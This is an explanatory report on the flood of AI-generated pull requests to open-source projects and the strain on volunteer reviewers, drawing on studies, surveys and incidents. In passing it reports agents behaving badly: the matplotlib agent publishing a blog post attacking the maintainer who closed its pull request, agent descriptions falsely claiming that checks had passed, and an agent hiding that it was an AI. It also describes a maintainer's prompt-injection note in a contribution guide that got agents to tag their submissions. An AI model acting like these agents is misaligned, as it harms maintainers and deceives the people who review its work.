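# Floods of AI-generated contributions to open source as an early case of agents degrading a shared commons

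## What is the shared resource, and who is drawing on it?

Open-source software has source code that anyone may read, copy, change and pass on. Many programming languages, web servers and scientific libraries are open source. Each project has maintainers, who have the authority to accept or reject changes, and many of them work unpaid. Strangers have always sent them code and bug reports. Since 2025, AI systems have produced a growing share of these submissions, and many projects now face a contribution flood, in which submissions arrive faster than the maintainers can assess them. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed 294 widely used projects and found that the number of proposed code changes rose in 2025 while the share accepted fell.

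Developers call the worst of this material AI slop, meaning output that looks competent and took little effort to make, but that someone else has to check. Some of it comes from people who paste in whatever a chatbot gave them, and some comes from coding agents. These are AI systems that carry out a software task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor and an account on GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. The episode is an early case of many people letting loosely supervised agents draw on an institution that depends on other people's unpaid attention.

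### The course of a pull request

Most outside code reaches a project as a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer must review before merging it into the project. GitHub's *About pull requests* lists the stages as copying the project, changing the copy, proposing the change, discussing it and merging it. In February 2026, one pull request went to matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The pull request became notorious for what happened afterwards, but most of the process was ordinary.

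The Matplotlib project had an open issue, an entry in its public list of things to fix, about replacing the function np.column_stack with faster ones. The issue was labeled "good first issue", which marks a small job suitable for a newcomer. An AI agent called MJ Rathbun took the job, using the account crabby-rathbun.

The contributor takes the next steps. Anyone who can see an open-source project can normally make a fork, a personal copy, and change it without the project's permission, as GitHub's *Pull requests* explains. The arrangement is popular with open-source projects because newcomers can start work without asking anyone first. Rathbun (2026), in *First Open Source Contribution*, described writing a script that replaced all 52 uses of the function across 20 files. The agent then opened the pull request.

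Matplotlib runs automatic tests on proposed changes. These were the first check on this one, and it failed almost at once. The old function treats a plain list of 19 numbers as a column and can set it beside a table of 19 rows. The replacement treats the same list as a row, so the two no longer fit together. In the edited description of the pull request, crabby-rathbun (2026) proposes replacing the old function only in certain places, described as safe. Automatic tests take little of anyone's time, but they catch only the errors that somebody thought to test for.

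After that, a person has to read the change. According to Afroz and colleagues, the reviewer must judge whether the code works, whether it fits the project's architecture, whether the tests cover it, and whether the project can maintain it in the long term. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) reports that the contributor's reputation, past dealings with the project and readiness to answer questions also count. If the reviewer asks for changes, the contributor makes them and the reviewer reads the code again.

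Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the matplotlib pull request without merging it. Mossdorf's *WTF*, a heise news story, reports that his closing note cited the account's own website. In an account excerpted in jmason.ie's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh says matplotlib already required any new code to involve a human who could demonstrate an understanding of the change. The agent responded with a blog post attacking Shambaugh, which made the case famous.

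If Shambaugh had merged the change, the maintainers would have become responsible for it. A contributor can leave the day after a merge, but the maintainers have to keep the code working through every later release. Rejecting contributions also takes time, and Afroz and colleagues quote one practitioner who complained that "rejecting them takes more time than just writing the code". Maintainers save time where they can. Raskin and colleagues collected 1,786 pull requests that projects had marked as slop, and in most cases the maintainer had given no reason.

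### What a review uses up

The shared resource is what *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) calls reviewer capacity, the time and expertise available to assess submissions. An hour spent reviewing one submission is lost to every other submission in the queue, whereas downloading matplotlib leaves it just as available to everyone else. A project can't relieve its reviewers by recruiting anyone willing, since few people know the code well enough to judge a change to it. One team in the paper's material had 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers, or five each.

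In *Rethinking the AI-Tool Use Policy for the agentic era*, a discussion on the forum of the software company Modular, one participant estimated that a certain small feature would have taken about an hour to write by hand, or about five minutes to request from an AI and look over. Either way, a maintainer would have had to review the result. Suppose, for illustration, that the review takes half an hour. An hour of writing by hand then creates half an hour of review work, while an hour of using AI can produce twelve such changes, which need six hours of review.

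If a change takes *w* hours to write and *r* hours to review, each hour of writing creates *r/w* hours of reviewing. AI has cut *w* drastically. It can also cut *r*, by summarising a change or running more tests on it. But as Baltes and colleagues argue, total review time still grows with the number of contributions so long as a person must check any part of each one.

The hours that a contributor once had to spend on a patch were also evidence to the reviewer that the contributor cared. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* describes this friction as a natural if imperfect filter, which also kept out people whom projects would have liked to have. LLVM, a project that makes components for compilers, says in its policy on AI tools that maintainers would often review anything sent to them, because sending it was a sign of interest from a possible long-term contributor.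 When a plausible patch takes five minutes to produce, sending one is weak evidence of interest. *You can contribute if you* (2026) models review time as an investment under uncertainty, in which a maintainer must decide whether to start on a submission, and how much effort to put into it, before knowing whether it is any good. Quick generation therefore lengthens the queue and also leaves reviewers with less to go on when they choose what to review first.

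Projects regain some reviewer capacity, partly because reviewing trains new contributors. Afroz and colleagues describe the usual path, from user to occasional contributor to core developer. A maintainer who corrects a beginner's patch may gain a colleague some years later, which is a large part of why projects stay open to strangers. LLVM encourages its maintainers to spend time on newcomers for this reason, and it forbids the use of AI on good first issues, which are meant to help newcomers learn. A patch from an unattended agent takes just as long to review but trains nobody, which a mentor quoted by Afroz and colleagues called "free work for robots".

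Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on someone other than the person who caused it. Here, the contributor decides to submit, and a reviewer has to spend time on the submission. Good submissions take up reviewers' time too, but they benefit the project in return. LLVM's policy is that a contribution should be worth more to the project than the time reviewers spend on it. The policy's term for contributions that fail this test is "extractive", which comes from Nadia Eghbal's book *Working in Public*. Eghbal defines an extractive contribution as one where the marginal cost of reviewing and merging it is greater than the marginal benefit to the project's producers.

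### Two kinds of commons

A commons is a resource that many people use and that its users or stewards must take care not to exhaust. Some commons are open to anyone, with no rules about who may take from them or how much. Governed commons have a known group of users, limits on what each may take, and penalties for exceeding those limits.

The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the open kind of commons famous in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). He described a pasture open to all, where a herdsman who adds an animal keeps nearly all the gain but shares the damage from overgrazing with all the others. Every herdsman has the same incentive, so they all keep adding animals until the pasture is ruined for everyone.

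In response to Hardin, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries and irrigation systems and found many groups that had looked after a shared resource for long periods under rules they wrote and enforced themselves. She drew eight design principles from the ones that lasted. But Hardin's prediction held up fairly well where the users were strangers who could not communicate.

An open-source project is partly closed and partly open. Only maintainers can merge changes, so access to the code has always been restricted. The review queue had very few restrictions, and anyone with an account could normally submit as many pull requests as they liked. Many of those who did were strangers. The 1,786 pull requests that Raskin and colleagues collected came from 1,074 accounts, at least half of which accounted for just one each. Baltes and colleagues conclude that reviewer capacity is a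 commons like Hardin's pasture, but the resemblance alone does not establish this, and the claim needs more testing.

### Degrees of autonomy

Those drawing on reviewer capacity are harder to identify, because a GitHub account can represent a careful programmer, a careless one, or a program running unattended. Older AI tools complete a line or block of code while a programmer types. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent as a language model in a loop: software carries out the action the model selects, returns the result to the model, and repeats this until the task seems complete.

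How much a person is involved in an agent's work is separate from how capable the agent is. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat autonomy as a design decision about how far an agent is built to run without its user's involvement. Developers can make a very capable agent ask permission before every action, or let a poor one run unattended. The paper's five levels range from a user who directs all the work to a user who only watches. The important questions for a maintainer are whether a person chose the target and whether a person read the change before sending it.

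Plenty of AI-assisted work meets both criteria. For example, a contributor might pick a bug, have a model draft the fix, then read and correct the draft and take responsibility for it. LLVM permits this and treats the contributor as the author.

Others choose the target but barely look at the result. In November 2025 the maintainers of OCaml, a programming language, rejected an AI-generated pull request of 13,000 lines, according to the timeline *OSS Is Going Just Great*. In remarks quoted by the programmer joshua stein (2025), the contributor said they had not written a single line but had "carefully shepherded AI over the course of several days". When asked about one choice in the code, they replied, "Beats me. AI decided to do so and I didn't question it." Several days is more effort than most slop gets, but the maintainers still received code that its contributor could not explain.

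A developer can also assign an issue to an agent and leave it to open the pull request. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) found that 58% of pull requests by GitHub's Copilot agent had no human intervention, which in that study means that nobody sent the agent back to do more work. Of the merged pull requests in that group, 62% had no commits from developers. These figures don't count setting the task, which a person had usually done, or deciding to merge.

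The most autonomous agents pick their own targets. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) separates the authority to carry out a task from the authority to initiate one. An agent that can initiate tasks can contribute to projects its operator has never heard of. (The operator is the person or organisation that sets an agent running and could stop it.) The matplotlib agent may have chosen its own target. In the AI Incident Database's copy of his post (2026), Shambaugh calls it an agent "of unknown ownership" that wrote its attack autonomously. But a pull request looks the same whether the agent found the issue itself or its operator pointed it there.

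An autonomous agent is one that chooses or submits contributions without a person approving each one. This includes an agent working on an assigned issue if it sends its patch to strangers before anyone has looked at it. Most projects with written rules on AI draw a similar line. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) found that 88 of 118 AI policies require a human in the loop. More autonomy makes little difference to how long a bad patch takes to read, but it allows many more to arrive, because an unattended agent isn't limited by a person's patience, which was the last limit on the contributor's side.

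### Why open source is a good place to look

Open-source projects do most of their work in public, so a researcher can read a patch, the argument about it and the decision, all with dates. Email inboxes, complaints departments and court registries may well have similar problems with AI-generated submissions, but outsiders can see little of what they receive.

Coding agents also began opening pull requests early and in large numbers. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (2026) draws on a collection of about 933,000 pull requests by five agents across 61,000 projects. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) reports that one of them, OpenAI's Codex, opened over 400,000 in two months. These figures measure agent activity, not unwanted submissions, since a developer who uses Codex on a private hobby project burdens nobody else.

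Open source is a severe test because anyone can contribute and volunteers handle the contributions. A company swamped with requests can hire staff or charge a fee, but a volunteer with a full queue is left to work longer, stop accepting contributions or quit, so strain should show quickly. An institution with a budget may therefore suffer less than these projects do.

The records are incomplete. Seven of the pull requests that Raskin and colleagues gathered were no longer available when they went to read them, and contributors had disclosed AI use in only 14% of the cases. Researchers mostly identify agents by the traces they leave, so a group of pull requests classified as human will include some made by agents.

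Even so, the record is good enough to examine some specific questions. How large is the flood, and how much of it comes from agents acting on their own? Does Hardin's pasture describe the problem well, and do AI agents hold back when they share a resource with others? Would better agents reduce reviewers' work, or only produce more submissions worth reading? Projects have tried bans, disclosure rules and closing to outside contributions. Which of these worked, and who is responsible for a submission when nobody can find the operator? Have Wikipedia, question sites and research archives, which also depend on attention that people volunteer, been degraded in the same way? How much can we infer from any of this about agents and shared institutions in general?

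## How large is the flood, and what has it done to projects?

There is no record of how many pull requests projects would have received without AI, so Afroz and colleagues estimated this from the two years before 2025 and compared their estimate with the number that arrived. They found a real increase, but a smaller one than the word "flood" suggests.

### The extra traffic in 2025

They began with a directory of projects that advertise good first issues. They kept the projects with at least 5,000 stars (GitHub's version of a "like"), at least 100 contributions a year and no gap in activity longer than six months. That left 294 projects, including Kubernetes and Grafana, which many companies use to run and monitor their servers. The data cover January 2023 to December 2025 and contain about 1.2 million pull requests and 820,000 issues from some 357,000 accounts.

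The missing number is called a counterfactual. Here it means the traffic these projects would have had in 2025 if things had gone on as before. The calculation has four steps:

1. Add up the pull requests in all 294 projects for each week, and do the same for issues. For the share of pull requests merged, give busy projects more weight.
2. Fit a statistical model to the weeks of 2023 and 2024. The model, a Bayesian structural time series, estimates the usual level of each series and how far it strays from that level in an ordinary week.
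3. Run the model forward through 2025 to get a forecast for every week, with a margin of error.
4. Subtract the forecast from what happened.

Suppose a group of projects received about 100 pull requests a week in 2023 and 2024, give or take 10, so the model forecasts about 100 a week for 2025. A single week with 107 would be within the normal variation, but a whole year averaging 107 would be hard to explain as chance, and the model would estimate the excess at 7%.

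The real result was close to that. Projects received 6.8% more pull requests than forecast, about 520 extra a week and 27,000 over the year. The share that maintainers merged was 1.06% lower than forecast. The number of issues was 8.12% below forecast, although Afroz and colleagues had expected a rise.

| 2025 compared with the forecast | All contributors | Recurring contributors | One-time contributors |
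|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per week | +520 (+6.8%) | +497 (+6.9%) | +25 (+5.8%) |
| Share of pull requests merged | −1.1% | −3.5% | −18.2% |
| Issues per week | −431 (−8.1%) | −453 (−12.4%) | +58 (+4.0%, not significant) |
| Share of issues completed | −3.4% | −8.1% | −10.3% |

A one-time contributor is an account that submitted exactly once to a project. The changes in the merged share are relative, so the 18.2% fall for this group means its merged share dropped from about 50% to about 41%.

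An extra 520 pull requests a week across 294 projects averages fewer than two per project, but some projects saw far larger increases. Kibana, Elastic's program for exploring data, averaged 303 pull requests a week in 2023, 364 in 2024 and 545 in 2025.

Recurring contributors sent about 497 of the 520 extra pull requests, so the usual picture of the flood as strangers with chatbots doesn't fit well. The 25 or so from one-time contributors work out at one extra per project every twelve weeks. But "recurring" covers both a paid engineer with ten years on the project and someone who sent two bad patches in one afternoon. The study doesn't separate these groups, though in a company's project like Kibana, many of the extra pull requests presumably came from the company's own staff, who had started using AI at work.

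Multiplying the number of pull requests by the share merged gives a rough count of those merged. That count was about 3% above the forecast for recurring contributors and about 13% below it for one-time contributors. Projects therefore got more usable work than forecast from recurring contributors, but also rejected more pull requests from them.

Extra volume alone can't account for the 18% fall in one-time contributors' success rate. Even if maintainers had merged none of the group's 25 extra pull requests a week, the rate would have fallen by only 5% to 6%. So either the rest of the group's submissions got worse too, perhaps because people who would once have written a patch by hand were now generating it, or maintainers became quicker to reject strangers' work. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, although the difference matters a good deal to a beginner with an honest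 patch.

### How far to trust the forecast

The study has no control group, because there are no similar projects that AI tools never reached. The result therefore includes the effects of whatever else changed in 2025. GitHub itself was growing, for example. The published figures imply a forecast of about 7,650 pull requests a week, almost exactly the average for 2023 and 2024. Because that forecast is close to flat, the excess includes any growth that would have happened in 2025 anyway.

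Afroz and colleagues ran a placebo test, repeating the calculation as if the change had come in January 2024. Nothing special happened that month, so a sound method should find no significant effect. The test found none for pull requests, which makes it less likely that the 6.8% is just ordinary growth. But it did find significant changes for issues. Issue traffic was already shifting before 2025, so the 8% fall is weak evidence of any effect from AI.

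Issue numbers rebounded sharply toward the end of 2025, when the share of issues completed was falling fastest. Afroz and colleagues suspect the rebound came late because tools that write patches matured early in the year, while agents that scan code and report bugs came later. That explanation is plausible, but it rests on a few months of data in a series that had already failed the placebo test.

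The figures are also inconsistent. The overall merge rate fell by 1.1%, while the rates for the two groups that make up the total fell by 3.5% and 18.2%. An average can't fall by less than both of its parts unless the mix shifts toward the more successful group, and here the mix hardly changed. The share of issues completed has the same problem, so the directions of these changes are more reliable than their exact sizes. The inconsistencies probably arise because each figure comes from a separately fitted forecast, and the forecasts don't quite agree.

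Afroz and colleagues' data probably understate the size of the flood, for two reasons. Because they were studying human participation, they removed accounts with a marker such as "[bot]" in the name. This excluded coding agents that submit under labeled accounts but kept agents like crabby-rathbun, whose account name has no such marker. The data also end in December 2025, two months before the matplotlib affair.

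### What maintainers have labeled as slop

Raskin and colleagues counted the pull requests that maintainers themselves had called slop, instead of estimating extra traffic. Their count runs to the end of July 2026. Maintainers often rename or label such pull requests, so the researchers searched 10,000 popular and mature repositories (a repository holds a project's code and its history) for titles and labels containing "slop", "ai spam" and similar terms. The search returned 1,959 pull requests. One of the researchers reviewed them and removed 173, some of them from projects where "slop" meant something else, which left 1,786.

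The first flagged pull request dates from July 2024. Only a handful followed each month for more than a year, then 13 in September 2025 and 50 in October. The steep rise came in 2026, after Afroz and colleagues' data end. Maintainers flagged 62 of the pull requests opened in January and 342 of those opened in May. June and July were about level with May, at 327 and 335, so the count may have levelled off or only paused.

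These pull requests were in just 76 of the 10,000 repositories, and half of the 76 had four or fewer. Two repositories accounted for 42% of the total. Hugging Face's transformers, a library for running AI models, had 454, and click, a Python package for building command-line programs, had 291. Those two may attract far more slop than other projects, or their maintainers may label it more diligently.

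The 1,074 accounts behind the pull requests look much more like the crowd of strangers missing from Afroz and colleagues' totals. They averaged 1.66 flagged pull requests each, though one account sent 52. In transformers alone, 298 accounts sent at least one. Blocking an account after its first flagged pull request does little, since most of these accounts weren't going to send a second. The two studies are compatible, because strangers can send much of the worst material while regular contributors send most of the extra material.

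Slop is hard to spot by its size. The typical flagged pull request had one commit (a saved set of changes), touched two files, and added or deleted 37 lines in total, though a few very large ones raise the average to nearly 1,800 lines. A study from before AI coding tools, covering 166,884 pull requests, found the same typical number of commits and files. Two-thirds of the flagged pull requests also linked to an issue, as a careful newcomer's would.

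Maintainers merged 11 of the 1,786 pull requests, or 0.6%, compared with about 85% in the older study. The comparison is partly circular, since a maintainer who labels a pull request slop has usually already decided against it. The speed of rejection is more informative. Half of the rejected pull requests were closed within about six and a half hours, and the typical one drew a single comment.

Fourteen percent of contributors disclosed their AI use upfront, and another 1.6% admitted it when a maintainer asked. About 4% protested against the label or the closure. So few protests suggest that maintainers were seldom badly wrong, though a beginner whose patch was just called "slop" may well leave without arguing.

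Maintainers' most common stated reason for flagging or closing a pull request was that it broke the project's AI policy (141 cases). In 122 cases the changes made no sense to the maintainer, and in 117 the only explanation was that the pull request looked AI-generated. Other frequent complaints were that the change was pointless (92), that it duplicated another open pull request (76), that the contributor hadn't shown any testing (67), and that the fix was wrong (64). Maintainers objected to AI on principle in only nine cases and suspected malicious code in three.

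Raskin and colleagues' table of reasons lists 439 cases in which maintainers gave none. This is the largest category but only about a quarter of the total, although the researchers write that maintainers gave no reason for most of the set. All but 100 of these cases came from transformers and click. The researchers suspect fatigue, with maintainers no longer explaining something they have already explained thirty times. They add that some projects may have a policy of not replying, or may discuss such cases in private.

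### Why the count is a lower bound

The real number of slop pull requests in these 10,000 repositories must be a good deal higher than 1,786. The count leaves out those that maintainers closed without a label, labeled "invalid", or deleted, as well as slop that reviewers merged without noticing. Raskin and colleagues can check how many of their finds were false, but they can't estimate how many cases they missed.

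The search can also overcount, because a clumsy patch that an inexperienced person wrote entirely by hand can get the same label. These mistakes would have to be very common to outweigh everything the search left out.

The rate of increase is less certain than the minimum count, because a search for the word "slop" also reflects the rapid growth in the word's use. LeadDev's *Open source has a big AI slop problem* (2026) reports that the Macquarie Dictionary made "AI slop" its word of the year for 2025. Some of the pull requests that maintainers labeled "slop" in May 2026 would have been closed as "spam" a year earlier.

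### What maintainers estimate

Maintainers' own estimates are far higher. The Linux Foundation's *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (2026), based on a survey of 234 contributors and maintainers, puts low-quality AI slop at one in four incoming pull requests. Rudra (2026), in *Red Hat Funded a Report*, points out that this figure is an estimate from 111 respondents, not a count. In projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was 31%. Among all maintainers, 59% reported more contributions than before, compared with 69% in the large projects.

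If the one-in-four figure held for the 294 projects in Afroz and colleagues' study, which received roughly 8,200 pull requests a week in 2025, about 2,000 a week would have been slop. Raskin and colleagues found 342 in the worst month across 10,000 repositories. Much of the gap must come from projects that don't label slop, but the figure is also hard to reconcile with the merge rates. If slop had grown from almost nothing to a quarter of all submissions, and maintainers had merged hardly any of it, the overall share merged would have fallen by far more than a few percent. The problem may have become much worse in 2026, after those data end. Maintainers may also merge more slop than they realize, or overestimate how much there is because they remember wasted evenings more easily than routine merges.

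Rudra reports that the Foundation recruited respondents through its own newsletters and social media and through partners including Red Hat, the software company that sponsored the report. The Linux Foundation invitation offered a discount on training courses for taking part. People with strong feelings about AI are more likely than others to spend 20 minutes on the survey. A survey like this is good for learning what worries maintainers, but weak as a measure of how common a problem is.

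Maintainers of large projects named burnout as a worry most often (63%), followed by the quality of contributions (60%). The order means very little, because only some of the 234 people surveyed maintain large projects and the gap is therefore at most about seven people. In smaller projects, code quality is still the main concern, Zorz (2026) reports in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*. Large projects have more people to share the work, but 64% of their maintainers said that reviews now take longer. A well-known project is also a better place to be seen contributing. One developer whom Afroz and colleagues quote blamed a tough job market, which gives people a reason to "farm GitHub contributions for resumes".

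In the same survey, 71% of maintainers said AI makes it easier for newcomers to start contributing. People who use AI estimated that it halves the time they spend writing code and cuts the time they spend reviewing by more than 40%. The estimate for reviewing seems to conflict with the complaint about longer reviews. Perhaps AI helps people read any one change faster, but the changes that now arrive need more careful reading.

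### Measured and reported harms

The fall in one-time contributors' success rate is the best-measured change for the worse, though all the doubts about the forecast apply to it. The fall harms newcomers if maintainers have become less patient with them, but if submissions have got worse, it is mostly a sign that reviewers' time is being wasted.

Nobody has measured how much reviewing time is wasted. The closest figure is an estimate by Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). Robinson said that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week, that some projects now get hundreds at once, and that a report might take two to eight hours. At that rate, a hundred reports would take 200 to 800 hours, or five to twenty weeks of full-time work. But this is one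 person's estimate, and it concerns bug reports, which a maintainer may have to reproduce before dismissing. A pull request that gets one comment and is closed the same day may have taken someone only a few minutes. The pull requests that take the most time are good enough to be worth reading in full, and many of those will never be labeled slop.

Some evidence on reviewing comes from GitHub Copilot, an earlier and milder AI coding tool. *AI-assisted programming may decrease the productivity of experienced developers* examined activity in open-source projects after Copilot was introduced. Output rose, but according to the paper's full title, experienced developers may still have become less productive because they had more code to maintain. The paper measures a burden of AI-assisted contributions but doesn't isolate the effect of slop or unattended agents.

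The evidence on burnout comes from personal accounts. Rémi Verschelde, who maintains the game engine Godot, wrote in a post cited by Raskin and colleagues that slop pull requests were "increasingly draining and demoralizing". Afroz and colleagues found 19 passages about the wellbeing of maintainers and mentors, and 77 about sheer volume, in the blogs, Reddit threads and mailing list they read. One person on the mailing list mentioned "multiple sub orgs taking the year off due to burnout" in the Python community.

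Much of this testimony is about human connection rather than hours. *When the Human Disappears* (Wasser, 2026) reports that fifteen maintainers who met at EuroPython 2026 and talked for more than two hours kept returning to the loss of that connection. A mentor quoted by Afroz and colleagues said that a beginner's patch used to show where the beginner was confused and which decisions had been hard, so a reviewer could help with those. The mentor said a language model hides these signs, and asked, "And now am I supposed to bond with Claude or Gemini?"

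So many similar accounts from people in unrelated projects make it hard to doubt that slop has made the work worse for some maintainers, but they don't show how many. All of them come from people who chose to speak, and none of these studies compares burnout before and after 2025, or between projects with a lot of slop and projects with little. Maintainers also burned out before AI slop. Raskin and colleagues cite research from 2020 on stress and burnout in open source, and GitHub notes that maintainers have always dealt with noise. Some who blame AI for their exhaustion might have been exhausted anyway.

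Closures are easier to verify, because projects announce them. InfoQ's *AI "Vibe Coding" Threatens Open Source as Maintainers Face Crisis* (2026) reports that tldraw, a drawing tool, now automatically closes every pull request from outside contributors, and that curl, a program for transferring data, stopped paying for bug reports after six years. Another project in Afroz and colleagues' material had blocked contributors for the first time in ten years. These maintainers explained their decisions, so the link to AI doesn't depend on a forecast. But we can't tell from a handful of well-known cases how many projects have quietly done the same.

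The most serious harm would be a shortage of future maintainers, which so far is only a prediction. Afroz and colleagues argue that a project that shuts out newcomers can look healthy for years, because newcomers take that long to become maintainers. Their figures can't test this, because a fall in the merge rate for one-time contributors, who by definition didn't come back, doesn't directly measure the effect on people who would have stayed. The share of first-time contributors who return with a second patch would be a better measure, but the study doesn't report it.

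## How much of the flood comes from agents acting on their own?

Nobody has measured what share of the flood comes from unattended agents, mainly because GitHub's public records don't show whether anyone read a change before it was submitted. The counts of extra traffic and of contributions labeled as slop don't separate agents working alone from people who use AI.

Account names don't reliably show whether an agent opened a pull request. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) notes that an agent may use either its own account or that of the user who started it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works under the developer's account and normally adds a line naming Claude as co-author. But *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that such lines are optional. Claude Code users can replace the text, users of the Cursor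 agent can switch theirs off, and the code editor Visual Studio Code changed its default for crediting Copilot in three consecutive releases. A new default can therefore suddenly make agents look more or less common.

Asking contributors doesn't help much either, since only 14% of those whose pull requests maintainers flagged as slop had disclosed AI use upfront. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated. The contributor said they had used AI only to complete lines of code, and the commits had no agent's signature. More than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment, but the evidence doesn't show who was right.

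Even if contributors answered honestly about using AI, maintainers would not know how closely they had supervised it. Suppose two people give the same agent the same bug and get the same patch. If one reads the whole patch and finds nothing to correct, and the other submits it unread, the maintainer receives identical pull requests.

### An invitation to agents

In March 2026 a maintainer of awesome-mcp-servers tried to get the agents to identify themselves. The project is a popular GitHub list of programs that let AI models use outside tools and data through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. Developers add their own programs by pull request, often as a first step toward getting them noticed.

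Glama's *Open Source Has a Bot Problem* describes how its maintainer, who writes as punkpeye, closed over 2,000 pull requests in twelve months. Early in 2026, the number arriving each day rose from a handful to 20, 50 or more. The descriptions started to read like templates, and some contained false claims that checks had passed. The maintainer realized that people were telling agents to submit their projects to popular lists, but sorting the agents from the humans by hand took too long.

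A user in the project's chat group jokingly suggested prompt injection, which means planting text where an AI system will read it and treat it as an instruction. The maintainer then added a note to the project's contribution guide telling automated agents that the project had "a streamlined process for merging agent PRs" and that adding three robot emojis to the end of a pull request's title would fast-track it. In fact, the maintainer gave priority to pull requests without the emojis.

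In the first 24 hours, 21 of 40 new pull requests carried the tag. The maintainer guessed that another 8 were automated but had not followed the instruction, which would bring the total to 29, or roughly 70%. Some of the agents also answered review comments, and at least one signed up for Glama's site and configured a working build of its program there, as the list requires.

Forty pull requests are a small sample. If they were independent, 21 out of 40 would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 38% to 67%. The uncertainty is greater if one operator sent several of them. The first day may also have been unusual. StarryWorm (2026), a contributor to the game engine Godot, put the number of tagged pull requests at over 400 after a month. That is about 13 a day, compared with 21 on the first day, but the share can't be calculated without the total number of submissions.

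The list also attracts people who are especially likely to use agents, because everything on it is software for AI models, and adding an entry to a list is easier to automate than fixing a compiler. The maintainer acknowledges that the problem is worse there than in other projects. The same caution applies to AutoGPT, a project for building AI agents, which had around 150 open pull requests when its maintainer spoke to GitHub in May. According to GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*, agents had written "a big chunk" of them.

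The tag would miss an agent that never opened the contribution guide, because the agent wouldn't know to add the emojis. It could also catch people, since the note in awesome-mcp-servers' *Contributing to Awesome MCP Servers* is visible to everyone and anyone who wanted a faster merge had a reason to add them. It seems unlikely that many of the 21 were people pretending to be agents, but the experiment can't show how many were.

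A bigger problem is that the tag doesn't show whether anyone supervised the agent. One operator could have chosen the list, read and approved the agent's description, and left the emojis in, in the hope of a faster merge, while another could have known nothing about the submission. The result is good evidence that agents wrote about half of one day's pull requests to this list, but we can't tell from it how many of those agents were acting on their own.

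### Godot considers a similar note

On April 17, 2026, StarryWorm proposed a similar note for Godot, with two changes. It would openly ask agents to disclose themselves, without falsely promising a faster merge. It would also be in a comment block, visible to agents reading the underlying text but not to people reading the formatted page. StarryWorm expected the note to miss some agents but, in theory, never to identify a human as an AI, which the project wanted "to avoid at all costs".

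Hiding the note deals with people who might add the tag to jump the queue, but not with those who use AI for only part of the work. In public remarks quoted in PC Gamer's *Open-source game engine Godot is drowning in 'AI slop' code contributions*, Rémi Verschelde of Godot complained that when maintainers ask contributors whether they used AI, they say they used it for the description because their English is bad. If the contributors are telling the truth, an assistant that wrote only the description could read the hidden note and tag a patch written entirely by a person.

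The incentives are also reversed, because the note at awesome-mcp-servers offered agents a benefit, while Godot already bans accounts that use autonomous agents. An operator who knows this has good reason to tell an agent not to identify itself, so a low number of tags at Godot would be weak evidence that few agents were submitting. Godot's 2026 policy announcement attributes the recent increase both to AI agents and to "humans submitting AI-generated code", but doesn't estimate how much came from each.

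### Accounts that submit too much

An account's history can be more revealing than any one pull request. Andrew Lamb works on Apache DataFusion, a program for querying data, where open pull requests rose from about 300 in the summer of 2026 to 500 by mid-October. The monthly number of accounts opening their first pull request more than tripled between June and October. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) reports that one account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours. Several accounts submitted to more than 20 repositories within 30 days, and some had sent over 500 pull requests. DataFusion's maintainers now use a script to find such accounts and label their submissions "Prolific Author".

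An agent called Kai Gritun spread its contributions even more widely. Gooding reports in *AI Agent Lands PRs in Major OSS Projects*, a post for the security company Socket, that it opened 103 pull requests across 95 repositories within two weeks of joining GitHub. Several went into major projects. The agent also wrote directly to maintainers and described itself as autonomous in one email, but its GitHub account didn't disclose that it was an AI.

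Numbers like these are strong evidence that nobody understood the changes well, because a person can't get to know 95 projects in two weeks. The numbers are weaker evidence that nobody was involved, because 103 pull requests in two weeks is about seven a day, and a person could start an agent and submit its work that often. A burst can also come from someone who prepared a dozen patches over a week and sent them in one evening.

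Looking for prolific accounts also misses many submissions. At least half the accounts behind the slop that Raskin and colleagues collected had sent just one flagged pull request. An unattended agent's account could also have only one if its operator gave it a new account for each project or stopped it after the first rejection.

### Finding agents by their traces

Researchers can cover far more projects by searching for the traces that agents leave. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched 128,018 GitHub projects for agents' configuration files, agents named as authors or co-authors, characteristic branch names (a branch is a separate line of work on the code), and labels on pull requests. They estimated that between 22% and 29% of the projects had adopted a coding agent by February 2026.

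Their method rarely labels human work as an agent's. When the researchers checked samples by hand, they found one false positive among 398 pull requests and eight among roughly 400 commits. They can't as easily check how much agent work they missed, since a user who removes the traces ends up in the human group.

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) gives some idea of how large the gap can be. It searched more than 180 million repositories and found 850,157 commits involving Claude Code in data running to October 2025. Searching for the agent's own email address as author, the kind of signal most adoption studies rely on, recovered only 3.3% of them. The results also depend on whether a study counts commits or pull requests. OpenAI's Codex has the most pull requests of any agent but hardly appears in commits, while a count based on pull requests misses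 79% of the projects whose commits show Claude Code. Combining the two counts still gives only a minimum.

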